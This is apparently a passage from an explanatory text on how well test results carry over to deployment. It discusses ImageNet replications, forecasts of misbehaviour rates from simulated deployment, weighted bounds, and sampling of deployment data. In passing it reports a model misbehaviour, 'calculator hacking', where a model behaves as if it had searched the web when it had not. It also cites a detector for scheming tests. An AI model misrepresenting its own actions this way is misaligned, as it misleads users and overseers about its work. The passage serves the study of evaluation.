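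Actual shifts are often much milder than the worst case. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and others built a new test set for ImageNet by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models that did better on the old test set generally did better on the new one. Two years later, John Miller and others found that, after rescaling, accuracy on shifted distributions rose nearly linearly with accuracy on the original one. This relationship held across many models and several kinds of shift, but was weaker for some shifts, including one between tissue images from different hospitals.

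Where such a line exists, a developer can measure some older models on the new distribution and then predict a new model's accuracy there from its ordinary test score. The prediction depends on the new model resembling the older ones. It also covers only average accuracy, so it gives little information about rare failures.

Williams and colleagues used simulated deployment to forecast how often a new model would misbehave. They had the new model write the next response in conversations with an earlier model. Across 60 combinations of a model release and a type of misbehaviour, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But many rates barely changed between releases, and for GPT-5.4 the forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change. They were better than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

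The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and the real software environment. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so changes in what users asked contributed less to the errors. Simulations are also likely to miss very rare failures, because a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

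A guarantee requires an assumption about the shift. If no case is more than W times as likely in deployment as in testing, then

R′(h) ≤ W · R(h).

With W = 10, a limit of 0.03% on the test distribution becomes 0.3% in deployment. For rare failures, this can be a much tighter bound than adding the total variation distance, which could be as high as 0.9 for the same W. If deployment includes a kind of input that never appears in the tests, no finite W is large enough. OpenAI's detector left 94.6% of real conversations unflagged but only about one in 10,000 scheming tests, so W for those tests is roughly 9,500 or more. That W turns the 0.03% limit into 285%, which is vacuous because a failure rate can't exceed 100%.

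If testers know how much more or less likely each case is in deployment than in the test, they can weight the results by these ratios, as in importance sampling. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives the weighted average as an unbiased estimate of the deployment risk. When only the mix of inputs changes and the correct answers stay the same, the ratios depend on the inputs alone. But large weights make the estimate less certain. With 10,000 cases and a largest weight of 10, Hoeffding's allowance rises from 1.2 to 12 percentage points. For whole conversations with a language model, the ratios are unknown and hard to estimate.

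Using such weights in training is less reliable. Zhai (2025) writes in *Contextures* that reweighting the examples usually doesn't work as expected, and that generalising well under distribution shift is extremely hard. Another approach, distributionally robust optimisation, trains the model for the worst distribution in a chosen set, so it doesn't protect against a shift outside that set.

Labelled examples from deployment reduce the need for assumptions. Ben-David and colleagues consider a weighted average of the two risks, with weight α on deployment and 1 − α on the original distribution. It differs from the deployment risk by at most

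(1 − α)(divergence + λ).

If the divergence and λ sum to 0.3, giving the deployment data a weight of 0.9 reduces the possible error to 3 percentage points. With a weight of 1, the original data drop out and the ordinary held-out bound applies to D′. A developer can collect deployment data by releasing the model to a small random share of users and reviewing a random sample of their conversations. The resulting bound holds as long as people keep using the model in the same way, but any failures in the sample will already have reached real users.
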